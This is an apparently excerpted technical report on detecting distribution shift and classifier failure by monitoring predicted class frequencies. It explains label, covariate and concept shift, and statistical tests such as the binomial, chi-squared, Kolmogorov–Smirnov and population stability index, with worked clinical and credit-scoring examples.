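# Monitoring class frequencies to detect distribution shift and classifier failure

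## What class frequencies are and what makes them change

A classifier is a program that assigns each item, such as an X-ray, an email or a card payment, to one of a fixed set of classes. A class's frequency is the share of items that fall into it. Comparing class frequencies in new data with those in older, trusted data takes little effort and can reveal that the data have changed or that the classifier has begun to fail.

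*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical clinic that trains a model in August to predict pneumonia from chest X-rays. About 0.1% of the patients in the training data have the disease, and for several months the model flags about 0.1% of new patients. In January it flags 5% of the past week's patients. The new diagnoses have not been checked, so the clinic does not know whether the model is still accurate or how common pneumonia now is. But the model has not changed and gives the same output for the same X-ray, so unless the jump is due to chance, the incoming X-rays must differ from the earlier ones. Lipton and his co-authors suspect that the true rate is even higher than 5%, since a model trained when pneumonia was rare should tend to classify doubtful cases as healthy. This reasoning assumes that pneumonia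 still looks the way it did in August.

Something similar happened in real hospitals in spring 2020. The Epic Sepsis Model scores inpatients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when a score reaches a threshold. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts around the arrival of COVID-19. The share of patients who generated an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before each health system's first case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of inpatients fell by 35%, which would have raised the share to about 14% if the number of alerts had stayed the same. But alerts also rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, and the University of Michigan paused them after nurses reported too many. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, and they note that hospitals had cancelled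 elective surgery, which left sicker patients in the beds. The increase could therefore have come from a model that was working well or from one that was not.

### Why operators count predictions

The direct way to check a classifier is to compare its answers with the correct ones, called labels. Once the classifier is in use, labels tend to arrive late, be expensive to obtain, or never arrive. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and found complaints in 15 of them that labels "arrive late, never, or are removed by corrective action". For example, if a hospital treats a patient early because a model predicted a readmission, this corrective action may prevent the readmission that would have confirmed the prediction.

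A classifier returns a valid answer to almost any input, including inputs it handles badly. Engineers call it a silent failure when the answer is bad but nothing crashes. The confidence scores that many classifiers attach to their answers are a poor safeguard. For example, speech recognisers of the mid-2010s, trained on clean recordings, did badly on noisy ones but often still gave high confidence scores.

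A classifier's predictions are always available and take no extra work to count. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, e-commerce and other industries. In six of the seven, teams used summary measures of the model's predictions as their main signal. One team expected about 5% positive predictions and treated a jump to 20% as a clear sign that "something is wrong with our population or something is wrong with the model". Teams also relied on prediction counts as a general check for faults in upstream data processing, but had to trace the cause by hand where they had no measurements upstream. In medicine, *TRIAGE*, a paper on assessing clinical AI models, likewise recommends watching for shifts in predicted risk where true outcomes are not immediately available.

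### True and predicted frequencies

Developers normally hold back some labelled data from training. Every item in this validation data, or reference set, has both a true class and a predicted one, so "class frequency" has two meanings. The true class frequency is the share of items that belong to a class, and the predicted class frequency is the share that the classifier assigns to it. With two classes, positive and negative, the true share of positives is called the prevalence, written π.

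A classifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly positive items that it labels positive, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative items that it labels positive. Precision is the share of items labeled positive that are truly positive. A confusion matrix is a table of how often items of each true class receive each predicted class, which is enough to calculate all three figures.

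Accuracy, the share of items a classifier gets right, is less useful when a class is rare. MIT's lecture notes *Class Imbalance, Outliers, and Distribution Shift* give the example of card fraud that makes up 0.2% of transactions. A classifier that always answers "not fraud" is 99.8% accurate but catches no fraud.

The predicted positive rate r follows from the prevalence and the two error rates. A share π of the items is truly positive, and the classifier flags a fraction TPR of them, which contributes TPR·π. The remaining share, 1 − π, is truly negative, and the classifier wrongly flags a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two parts gives

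r = TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π)

This is the law of total probability, and it holds exactly on any data set, even after a distribution shift, provided that TPR and FPR are the rates on that same data set. In practice, an operator without new labels knows TPR and FPR only from the reference set.

A classifier with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, applied to data where 10% of items are truly positive, flags 0.90 × 0.10 = 9% of all items correctly and 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% wrongly. The predicted frequency r is therefore 13.5%, which overstates the true frequency by 35% even though nothing has gone wrong. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) discusses this bias in "classify and count", the naive method of estimating prevalence, which overestimates the positive class when the classifier produces more false positives than false negatives and underestimates it when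 it produces fewer.

With a rarer class, the gap between the flag rate and the true rate can be very large, because most flags are false positives. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a model with a TPR of 62% and an FPR of 12.4% on 31,951 hospitalisations, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The formula gives a flag rate of about 14%, more than four times the true rate. About 12 of those 14 percentage points come from patients without sepsis. The implied precision is 14.5%, which matches the published figure.

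The same reasoning covers any number of classes. For each predicted class, take every true class in turn, multiply its frequency by the fraction of its items that end up in the predicted class, and add up the products. In matrix form:

predicted frequencies = confusion matrix × true frequencies

Here each column of the matrix belongs to one true class and sums to 1. In the two-class example, the column for the negative class is (0.95, 0.05) and the column for the positive class is (0.10, 0.90). Multiplying the matrix by the true frequencies (0.90, 0.10) gives predicted frequencies of (0.865, 0.135), so 13.5% of predictions are positive, as before.

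### Three kinds of shift

For a fixed classifier, r can change because of a change in π, TPR, FPR or several of these. Researchers instead group the causes by which part of the relation between inputs and classes has changed. Below, x is the input and y is the true class.

Label shift means that the class proportions p(y) change while the distribution of items within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. An example is a pneumonia outbreak that doesn't change how pneumonia looks on an X-ray. González and colleagues call this "prior probability shift" and list "target shift", "prior shift" and "global drift" as other names for it. Lipton and colleagues prove that a classifier's error rates within each class stay the same under label shift, because the prediction depends on the true class only through the input. TPR and FPR therefore carry over from the reference set, and only π changes.

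Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the distribution of labels for a given input, p(y|x), does not. The MIT notes give the example of a diabetes model trained on hospital data from Boston and deployed in India. The model's error rates may change, because the new data may contain a larger share of inputs that the model often gets wrong. The new data may also contain a larger share of positives.

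Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the distribution of correct labels for a given input. For example, someone who watched a lot of travel videos before the pandemic was likely to buy plane tickets, but in March 2020 the same viewing habits suggested different purchases. If only p(y|x) changes and the inputs stay the same, a fixed classifier returns the same outputs, so r does not change.

Whether label shift or covariate shift fits depends largely on whether the classes cause the inputs or the inputs cause the classes. Diseases cause symptoms, so label shift is the natural assumption in diagnosis, and Lipton and colleagues show how assuming covariate shift instead can go wrong. If a model's only input is whether the patient coughs, covariate shift would require the probability of pneumonia given a cough to stay constant, but in an epidemic that probability may rise sharply. Some changes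 satisfy both definitions. González and colleagues give an example with two classes whose inputs never overlap. Changing the class proportions alters the mix of inputs, but the distribution of inputs within each class and the correct label for each input stay the same. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, label shift and covariate shift cannot be distinguished from data alone. An operator who says a change is label shift is therefore making a claim about how the data arose, and needs a reason for it from outside the counts.

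### Two explanations for the same count

Suppose the classifier in the running example, which flagged 13.5% of items at validation, now flags 18% of a batch large enough to rule out chance.

Perhaps there are more positives. If TPR and FPR have held, solving the formula for π gives (0.18 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 15.3%. Or perhaps the prevalence is still 10% and the FPR has doubled to 0.10, say because a new scanner makes healthy patients look ill. Then r is 0.09 + 0.09, again 18%. Per 10,000 items the possibilities look like this:

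| | At validation | More positives | More false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 1,000 | 1,529 | 1,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 900 | 1,376 | 900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 450 | 424 | 900 |
| Total flagged | 1,350 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Missed positives | 100 | 153 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.2% | 90.0% |
| Precision | 67% | 76% | 50% |

If the prevalence has risen, a larger share of the flags are correct, and the sensible response may be to find more staff to handle them. If the FPR has doubled, half of the flags are wrong and the classifier needs repair. A shift is harmful if it lowers performance by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. With a tolerance of two percentage points of accuracy, the doubled FPR is harmful and the higher prevalence is not. This depends on the choice of measure, because the rise in prevalence also adds 53 missed positives per 10,000 items, which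 an operator who cares mainly about missed cases might well consider harmful.

The total of 1,800 isn't enough to determine which column is correct, because the formula is one equation with three unknowns. Infinitely many combinations between the two extremes also fit. A higher TPR alone can't explain the rise, since even a TPR of 1 would only bring r to 14.5%. Covariate shift, however, naturally changes prevalence and FPR together. For example, the original figures could come from a mix of two sources, both with a TPR of 0.90. The first supplies 80% of the items and has 5% prevalence and an FPR of 4%, while the second supplies 20% and has 30% prevalence and an FPR of 10.4%. If the second source's share grows to about 37%, r again reaches 18%, this time with a prevalence of 14.3%, an FPR of 6.0% and an accuracy of 93.5%. The overall FPR rises even though the classifier's TPR and FPR on each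 source stay the same.

For a very rare class, the two explanations differ much more. If the pneumonia model catches 90% of cases, it must have had an FPR of about 0.01% to flag only 0.1% of patients when 0.1% were ill. If both rates still hold in January, the 5% flag rate implies a true prevalence of about 5.5%, which fits the suspicion that the real figure is higher than the predicted one. If the prevalence is still 0.1%, the FPR has risen to about 4.9% and roughly 98 of every 100 flagged patients are healthy. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) remark in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* that an alarm of this kind "has an ambiguous meaning", and the clinic needs labels or further assumptions to tell an epidemic from a broken model.

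### When true labels arrive

When the true classes become known, an operator can monitor their frequencies directly. Suppose labels show that 15.3% of new items are positive, compared with 10% in the reference set. The classifier's errors don't affect this measurement, so something upstream of the classifier has changed. The change may be in the data or in the labelling. For example, a revised diagnostic guideline or a new team of annotators can change the frequency of positives even if the patients stay the same.

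The 15.3% figure gives no information about the classifier, because it would be the same if the classifier had never run. Even combined with the 18% flag rate, it doesn't determine the classifier's accuracy. Both numbers are consistent with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, which give an accuracy of 94.2%, and with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of about 0.086, which give 88.1%. To find out which rates hold, someone has to match labels with predictions item by item and fill in the confusion matrix again.

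It also matters which items receive labels. If reviewers look only at flagged items, the share of positives among their labels estimates precision, which would be about 67% in the running example even though the prevalence is 10%. If the operator acts on every flag, those actions may affect the outcomes. Some of the teams that Leest and colleagues interviewed avoid this by not acting on the model's predictions for a small share of traffic. Others cannot, because regulation forbids withholding action or the consequences of a missed case are too serious.

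## Setting the expected frequencies and testing a batch against them

The 18% flag rate in the running example is informative only because the operator expected 13.5%. A batch test needs expected frequencies from trusted data and a calculation of how much a batch's frequencies can differ from them by chance. If the expected frequencies are wrong, a careful calculation only makes a false alarm more convincing.

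### Choosing the reference set

The expected frequencies should come from data that the classifier did not train on. Classifiers usually make fewer errors on their training items than on fresh ones, and this changes how often they predict each class. Suppose the classifier in the running example has a TPR of 0.99 and an FPR of 0.01 on its training data. It flags 10.8% of those items but 13.5% of fresh items from the same population. An operator who expects 10.8% would see about 27 more flags than expected in an ordinary batch of 1,000, from the first day.

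Lipton and colleagues avoid this by splitting the labelled data at random, training on one half and measuring the confusion matrix on the other. They add that reusing the training half makes better use of the data but introduces a small bias that they don't know how to quantify. Someone monitoring a classifier already in service doesn't face this choice, because all the newly labelled data can serve as the reference.

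The operator should compare the classifier's predicted frequencies on new data with its predicted frequencies on reference data, so that the same bias is present in both. The true prevalence is the wrong expected value because a classifier's flag rate normally differs from it even when nothing has changed. The comparison doesn't need labels for the reference set, but without them the operator can't tell how well the classifier was working at the time.

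The reference can stay fixed or move with the data. Brugman, Sostak and colleagues (2022) describe *popmon*, a monitoring package from ING Bank that offers both. With a rolling reference, the package compares each period with the ones just before it (ten by default), so a slow trend gradually becomes part of the baseline. They recommend a fixed reference for a trained classifier, because the classifier's performance depends on how closely new data resemble its training data. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) also uses a fixed reference, for a classifier that flags unsafe text. Its monitor collects reference scores during normal operation and then freezes them, because the statistical tests are valid only if the reference doesn't adapt.

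### Keeping the reference comparable

Developers often deliberately change the class proportions of a validation set. If positives are rare, a random sample may contain too few to estimate the TPR, so developers add more. Lipton and colleagues advise equal class sizes for someone who can choose which items to label and knows nothing about the future class proportions. Such a set is good for measuring error rates but gives the wrong expected frequency. With half positives and half negatives, the classifier in the example flags 47.5% of items, so a rate of 13.5% on live data would look like a sharp drop in positives.

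The error rates from a balanced set remain usable if the developers picked items at random within each class. The operator can put them into the formula for r together with the prevalence expected in use. That prevalence must come from another source, such as hospital records, and each percentage point of error in it moves the expected flag rate by 0.85 points. A safer option is to run the classifier on a random sample of live data from a period when someone has checked its accuracy.

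The operator needs a new reference whenever the model version or decision threshold changes. If the operator lowers the threshold so that the TPR rises to 0.95 and the FPR to 0.08, the flag rate becomes 16.7% even if the data stay the same. Changes to the steps before the classifier, such as image resizing, can have the same effect. Storing the reference items, and not only their counts, lets the operator run the new version on them and get the new expected frequency within minutes.

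It often helps to keep a separate reference for each segment. Suppose the two sources in the earlier example of covariate shift are hospitals. The flag rate is 8.3% at one and 34.3% at the other. Both rates stay constant, but the overall rate rises to 18% as the second hospital's share of items grows. With a reference for each hospital, the operator can see immediately that only the mix has changed. Separate references also help when a clinic sees booked patients on weekdays and emergencies at weekends, or when a pneumonia model's reference covers August but not January.

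Segments can also reveal changes that cancel out in the total. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) discusses this for credit scorecards, which are models that estimate the probability that a borrower will default. Two customer attributes can shift and push the predicted risk in opposite directions, and an analyst who looks only at the average risk would wrongly conclude that the population is stable. However, each segment has fewer items than the total, which makes its flag rate noisier, and running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm.

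### What a change in predicted frequencies proves

The method that Lipton and colleagues call black box shift detection rests on two mathematical results. One concerns label shift. They prove that the true class frequencies have changed if and only if the predicted ones have, provided that three conditions hold:

- Any change in the data is a label shift.
- Every class in the new data also occurs in the reference data. A new disease, for example, has no column in the old confusion matrix.
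- The confusion matrix is invertible, which means that two different sets of true frequencies can never produce the same predicted frequencies.

With two classes the proof takes one line. Under label shift TPR and FPR stay the same, so subtracting the old flag rate from the new one gives

change in r = (TPR − FPR) × change in π

In the example the factor is 0.85, so r changes whenever π does. The matrix is invertible unless TPR equals FPR, in which case the classifier flags positives and negatives at the same rate and is useless anyway.

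With three or more classes, a fairly good classifier can fail the third condition. For example, a classifier might separate healthy patients from those with pneumonia but split both viral and bacterial cases evenly between the two pneumonia labels. If viral cases then rise by three percentage points and bacterial cases fall by three, every predicted frequency stays the same. The condition also fails if a class is so rare in training that the classifier never predicts it. Lipton and colleagues suggest either merging the affected classes or using soft predictions, which are the classifier's predicted probabilities. Merging keeps the rest of the monitor working but gives up on telling the merged classes apart. Soft predictions can help because a classifier that never outputs "pneumonia" may still give it a higher probability for patients who have it than for healthy ones.

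The other result doesn't assume label shift. It generalizes the earlier reasoning about the pneumonia clinic. If a fixed classifier's predicted frequencies change, the inputs must have changed, whether the cause is an epidemic, a new scanner or a new mix of hospitals. The argument fails if the classifier itself has changed, for example through an unannounced software update.

The input distribution can also shift without changing the predicted class frequencies. The same share of inputs still falls into the region the classifier assigns to each class, but the inputs within a region may be quite different from before. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, concede that such cases are trivial to construct, but speculate that they may be exceedingly unlikely when nobody is trying to deceive the classifier. That may be right when the frequencies stay exactly equal, but in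 practice the bigger worry is a shift that changes the counts too little to notice.

Both results are about the underlying frequencies, but an operator has only counts from a finite batch. The tests below estimate whether chance alone could explain the difference between the batch's frequencies and the expected ones.

### Testing one batch for one class

Suppose the classifier flags 180 of 1,000 new items. If the true flag rate is still r₀ = 0.135 and the items are independent, the number of flags X follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of k or more flags among n items is

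P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) · r₀ⁱ · (1 − r₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. For 180 or more flags this comes to about 1 in 27,000. An operator who would also react to a fall should double the figure, to about 1 in 13,000. This is the exact binomial test. The result is a p-value, the probability of a deviation at least this large if nothing has changed, and the operator signals an alarm if it falls below a significance level α such as 5% or 1%. For a single batch, α is the false alarm rate.

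For large batches, a normal approximation is easier to work with:

z = (r − r₀) / √(r₀(1 − r₀) / n)

The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the flag rate. Here it is 1.08 percentage points, so z = 4.5 / 1.08 = 4.2. If nothing has changed, about 95% of batches have a z between −1.96 and 1.96, or roughly 114 to 156 flags.

Both calculations treat 13.5% as exact, which it rarely is. If it comes from a reference set of 1,000 items, its standard error is 1.08 points, the same as the batch's, and the true rate at validation could easily have been 15%. The test then has to compare two samples with each other.

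The usual choice is the chi-squared test of homogeneity, which Rabanser and colleagues use for hard predictions. The operator builds a table with one row for the reference set, one row for the new batch and one column for each predicted class. The expected count in each cell, E, is its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total. With O for the observed count,

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E, summed over all cells

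If both samples come from the same distribution, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom, where C is the number of classes. In the example, the reference set has 135 flags and the batch has 180. Together they have 315 flags in 2,000 items, so the expected counts for each sample are 157.5 flagged and 842.5 unflagged items. All four observed counts differ from their expected counts by 22.5, which gives an X² of 7.6, above the 5% threshold of 3.84 for one degree of freedom. With two classes, X² is the square of the two-sample z statistic, which here is 2.8.

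The size of the reference set makes a large difference. The following figures all describe the same batch with 180 flags, compared with references that each had a flag rate of 13.5%:

| Items in the reference set | z | X² | p-value (normal approximation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 15.4 | 0.009% |
| Rate treated as exact | 4.2 | 17.3 | 0.003% |

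With a reference set of 200 items, the rise to 18% is not significant even at the 10% level. Reference sets this small are used in practice. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* uses 100 or 200 scores in its main experiments. Enlarging the reference set is an efficient way to gain power, because the operator does it once and every later batch benefits. Treating an estimated rate as exact gives smaller p-values but makes the test less reliable, because some of those p-values are small only because the reference set was unrepresentative by chance.

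The chi-squared test doesn't show which class has changed. To find out, the operator can check which cells contribute most to X², or test each class separately with a stricter threshold. The same test also works on true labels when they arrive. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation of a software library for checking data sets, recommends the test for comparing the label frequencies of two data sets because it needs no model and its result is easy to interpret.

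All of these tests assume that the items are independent, but items in real data often are not. A patient may have several X-rays, and a spam campaign may send the same email a thousand times. If the 1,000 items in the example came in groups of four near-copies, the batch would carry about as much information as 250 independent items, and z would fall from 4.2 to 2.1. The flag rate may also vary from week to week for harmless reasons. Brugman and colleagues report that measurements over time typically have a wider spread and heavier tails than the normal distribution.

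An operator with enough history can measure this variation directly. Suppose the weekly flag rate had a standard deviation of 2 points over the reference period, compared with the 1.08 expected from chance alone. A rise of 4.5 points is then only 2.25 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, a deviation at least that large in either direction has a probability of 2.4%. Chebyshev's inequality, which Brugman and colleagues cite because it holds for a wide class of distributions, gives only an upper bound of 1/2.25², or 20%.

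### Testing the scores

Hard predictions discard information. If the threshold is 0.5 and the scores of many healthy patients drift from 0.1 to 0.4, the flag rate doesn't change. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test instead compares the whole distribution of scores. Its statistic D is the largest difference, over all values s, between the share of scores at or below s in the reference set and the share in the new batch. If neither sample has shifted, a suitably scaled D follows the Kolmogorov distribution, which is the same for any continuous score. Rounding the scores to one or two decimals creates ties, and the standard threshold for D then produces fewer false alarms than intended and has less power to detect real shifts.

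With two classes, one test is enough because the two probabilities add up to 1. With K classes, Rabanser and colleagues test each class's score separately. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm in 40% of unchanged batches. They therefore apply the Bonferroni correction and report a shift only if the smallest of the K p-values is below α/K, or 0.5% for ten classes. This keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below α however the scores depend on each other. Less cautious methods typically need assumptions about that dependence. DataEval also offers a false discovery rate correction, which limits the share of alarms that are false and suits an operator who mainly wants to know which scores have moved.

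Comparing the full score distributions makes the KS test less sensitive than the chi-squared test to a change at the decision threshold. In the running example, the two distributions differ by 4.5 percentage points there, so D is at least 0.045. With 1,000 items in each sample, D must exceed about 0.061 to be significant at the 5% level. If the gap is no larger at any other score, the KS test gives a p-value of about 26%, while the chi-squared test on the same data gives 0.6%. The KS p-value accounts for chance gaps at every possible score, whereas the chi-squared test compares the samples only at the decision threshold. For a rare class, the relevant scores lie in the upper tail, where the KS test is relatively weak. The Anderson–Darling test gives more weight to the tails and may work better for rare classes, although DataEval warns that it may react to noise there that doesn't affect performance.

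*Drift Detection for Multiclass Classification Model Outputs*, from the documentation of the NannyML monitoring library, applies both tests to synthetic data about three types of credit card, in ten batches of 6,000 items. In the first five batches, the chi-squared test on predicted classes gives values between 0.2 and 2.9, far below the threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom. But the KS tests on the scores raise two isolated alarms in those batches, with p-values of 1% and 2.2%. Fifteen tests at an uncorrected 5% should produce 0.75 false alarms on average, so two are not surprising. A Bonferroni correction for three scores lowers the threshold to 1.7% and removes the alarm at 2.2%. It doesn't correct for the number of batches, which is a separate problem for anyone who tests every week. From the sixth batch on, every test signals a change, with chi-squared values above 130.

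The KS test is unsuitable for hard predictions with more than two classes because it adds up shares from the lowest value to the highest, and classes such as "viral", "bacterial" and "healthy" have no natural order. Du Pisanie and colleagues make this point about the channels through which customers apply for credit.

### The population stability index

Banks mostly use a different measure, the population stability index (PSI). With qⱼ for the frequency of class j in the reference set and pⱼ for its frequency in the new data,

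PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(pⱼ / qⱼ), summed over all classes

The population stability index (PSI) is zero if the frequencies have not changed and grows with the difference. The classes are often bands of a credit score, but the formula works for any set of frequencies. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index to a 1994 book on credit scoring by E. M. Lewis, who also supplied the customary cut-offs. A PSI below 0.1 requires no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 should be investigated, and a value above 0.25 indicates a material change that may require a new model.

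For the running example,

PSI = 0.045 × ln(0.18 / 0.135) + (−0.045) × ln(0.82 / 0.865) = 0.0129 + 0.0024 = 0.015

This batch is stable by the customary rule, although the chi-squared and binomial tests both reject chance as an explanation. Under that rule, the flag rate would have to reach about 26% to warrant an investigation and about 34% to warrant a new model.

Several statisticians have criticised the cut-offs for not accounting for sample size or the number of classes. If nothing has changed and the reference frequencies are exact, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the batch size and k is the number of classes. The PSI due to chance therefore shrinks as the batch grows. In the running example, n × PSI is 15.3, which exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.84.

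With small samples, the fixed cut-offs cause false alarms. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples of 50 borrowers in ten equally common classes with no shift, and the PSI still reached 0.25 in 24% of them. They also report an anonymised bank portfolio of 50 borrowers in five risk grades, where the bank expected 10 in each grade and found 2, 9, 12, 13 and 14. The PSI is 0.31, above the 0.25 cut-off at which the model may need rebuilding, but a chi-squared test gives a statistic of 9.4, just below the 5% threshold of 9.49.

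With large samples, chance alone is very unlikely to push the PSI up to the cut-offs. Du Pisanie and Visagie (2020), in *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, simulated samples of 1,000 to 1,000,000 customers in ten equal classes, again without a shift. They drew a million samples of each size, and the PSI never reached 0.1. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would use a threshold of about 0.017 for 1,000 customers and 0.00017 for 100,000.

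The absence of false alarms is not necessarily a defect. The PSI can be defended as a measure of how large a change is, which should not depend on the sample size. But then its cut-offs should correspond to changes that matter, and nothing in their history links them to any particular loss. The PSI also depends on how the operator groups the classes. In an example from Du Pisanie and Visagie, the frequencies of ten classes change from 10% each to alternating values of 5% and 15%. The PSI is 0.275, which counts as a material change. Merging each neighbouring pair gives five classes that contain 20% each both before and after the change, so the PSI is zero.

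The rule can be dangerously lax for a monitor with two classes when one of them is rare. If the pneumonia model's flag rate rises fiftyfold, from 0.1% to 5%, the PSI is only 0.19, which is below the cut-off for a material change.

### Small expected counts

The chi-squared distribution is an approximation, and it is inaccurate when a class's expected count is very small. A common rule of thumb is to require an expected count of at least five in every cell. Suppose the pneumonia clinic sees 200 patients a week and expects to flag 0.1% of them, or 0.2 on average. If it flags two in one week, the normal approximation gives z = 4.0 and a one-sided p-value of about 1 in 35,000. The exact binomial probability of two or more flags is 1.7%, or 1 in 57, so this would happen by chance about once a year.

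For a single class, the exact binomial test is the simplest remedy, but it can't detect a fall in the class's frequency from one week's data, because zero flags is the most likely result in an ordinary week. The clinic would need about 3,000 patients without a flag before the absence became significant at the 5% level.

With several classes, simulation can replace the approximation. Du Pisanie and colleagues give a procedure that works for the PSI, X² or nearly any other measure of difference:

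1. Draw a random batch of the same size as the real one, using the reference frequencies as probabilities.
2. Calculate the measure for this simulated batch.
3. Repeat many times and sort the results.
4. Use the value that only 5% of the results exceed as the threshold for a 5% test.

The p-value is the share of simulated results at least as large as the real one. This version of the test treats the reference frequencies as exact. If the reference set is small, the operator can pool it with the new batch and draw both samples from the pooled frequencies.

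The PSI also becomes infinite when a class occurs in one data set but not in the other, because the formula contains a logarithm. Potgieter and colleagues avoid this by skipping classes with no items in the new data, but this leaves any class that has vanished out of the index. Merging rare classes or waiting for a larger batch works for all the tests. Merging hides any shift from one merged class to another, and waiting delays the alarm, so the right choice depends on whether the operator would respond differently to each rare class.

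### Statistical significance and the size of a change

A significant result means that chance is a poor explanation for the difference. It doesn't mean that the difference is large. The two are linked through the batch size:

z = √n × effect size, where effect size = (r − r₀) / √(r₀(1 − r₀))

The effect size depends only on the two rates. In the running example it is 0.13, and multiplying it by √1,000 gives the z of 4.2. A batch of 100 items with the same flag rate has a z of only 1.3, so a change that would add a third to the staff's workload could be mistaken for chance. A batch of 100,000 items with a flag rate of 13.9% has a z of 3.7, even though it contains four extra flags per 1,000 items.

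Du Pisanie and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sample of 100,000 customers whose share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The p-value is 0.15%, and they expect most practitioners to agree that the change is unimportant. They discuss several measures that don't depend on sample size. Besides the effect size, there is the largest relative change in any class and the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two frequencies for each class. Applied to their example and to the two from this report's first section, the measures give quite different impressions:

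| Change in frequency | PSI | Effect size | Largest relative change | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 50.5% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1% | 99.5% |
| 13.5% to 18% | 0.015 | 0.13 | 33% | 95.5% |
| 0.1% to 5% | 0.19 | 1.55 | 4,900% | 95.1% |

The overlap is nearly the same for the second and third rows because it counts percentage points, and both changes are between four and five points. The relative change differs sharply between them, but it exaggerates trivial changes in tiny classes. For example, a class that goes from one item in 10,000 to two has doubled. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose a weighted average of the effect sizes and treat values above 0.1 as practically significant, which would include the running example. This threshold is also a rule of thumb, based on their simulated scorecards. Operators have to judge how much change to accept from its consequences, because no measure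 can settle that.

Limits on the flag rate can be based on the loss of accuracy an operator will tolerate. Suppose the prevalence is constant. If only the FPR rises, every additional flag is an error, so a two-point loss of accuracy appears as a two-point rise in the flag rate. If only the TPR falls, every missing flag is an error, and the flag rate drops by the same amount as the accuracy. An operator who tolerates a two-point loss could therefore accept flag rates from 11.5% to 15.5%. This reasoning fails if both error rates change at once, since surplus and missing flags can offset each other. The upper limit can also be based on workload. If the staff can review 160 flags per 1,000 items, the limit is 16%, whatever the cause of the increase.

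The operator can then test whether the flag rate has left the tolerated range instead of whether it has changed at all. Du Pisanie and Visagie argue for restating the hypothesis this way because hardly any population stays exactly the same. In the example, if the true rate were 15.5%, the edge of the range, the exact binomial probability of 180 or more flags would be about 1.8%. The batch is therefore good evidence that the rate has moved by more than two points, though the evidence that it has moved at all is much stronger.

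DataEval takes a cruder approach in one of its detectors, which measures how well a neural network can reconstruct the new inputs. It calculates significance as if no batch had more than 75 items, so that trivial differences in large batches don't cause alarms. With the same cap, a test on a flag rate of 13.5% would ignore any rise to less than about 20%. The cap sets this tolerance without regard to how much harm a change would do.

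Potgieter and colleagues develop the idea of a tolerated range into a system with three outcomes. The operator chooses a tolerable shift δ and a larger shift Mδ that would be unacceptable. A batch is red if its deviation is too large to be plausible under a shift of δ, green if it is too small to be plausible under a shift of Mδ, and amber in between. With δ = 2 points, Mδ = 4 points and their suggested error rates of 5% and 10%, their formulas give these limits for batches of 1,000 items:

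| Outcome | Number of flags above the expected 135 | Total flags |
|---|---|---|
| Green | up to 26 | up to 161 |
| Amber | 27 to 37 | 162 to 172 |
| Red | 38 or more | 173 or more |

The limits for a fall mirror these. The batch with 180 flags is red. Under exact binomial calculations, the actual error rates for a rise are about 6% and 13%. These are somewhat above the nominal values because the formulas use the variance of the reference rate even when the rate has changed.

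Potgieter and colleagues recommend setting δ to a multiple of the standard error of the least variable class. The tolerance then shrinks as the batch grows, so smaller changes set off an alarm. In one of their bank examples, with 10,000 borrowers in 20 grades, the method gives a red result at a PSI of 0.0045. An operator who wants a tolerance based on the consequences of a change should set δ in percentage points and keep it the same for all batch sizes.

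The tolerance δ can decide whether a batch passes. If the operator in the running example tolerates three points instead of two, and keeps M at 2, the green zone extends to 181 flags and the same batch passes. Anyone who picks δ after seeing the 180 flags can choose whether the batch passes, so the operator should write down δ, the error rates and the batch size before the first batch arrives.

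## How often such tests detect a shift in experiments

A test's power, the probability that it detects a real change, depends on the classifier, the kind of shift, the batch size and the significance level. Researchers measure power by deliberately changing part of a labelled dataset and counting how often the test detects the change.

### Thinning out one digit

Lipton and colleagues did this with MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They split the images at random into training, validation and test sets of 20,000 each, then removed some of the fives from the training and validation sets. The test set, which stood in for new data, kept all its fives, so fives were more common there than in the other two sets. They trained a small neural network to recognise the digits, then used a KS test to compare its outputs on the validation and test sets.

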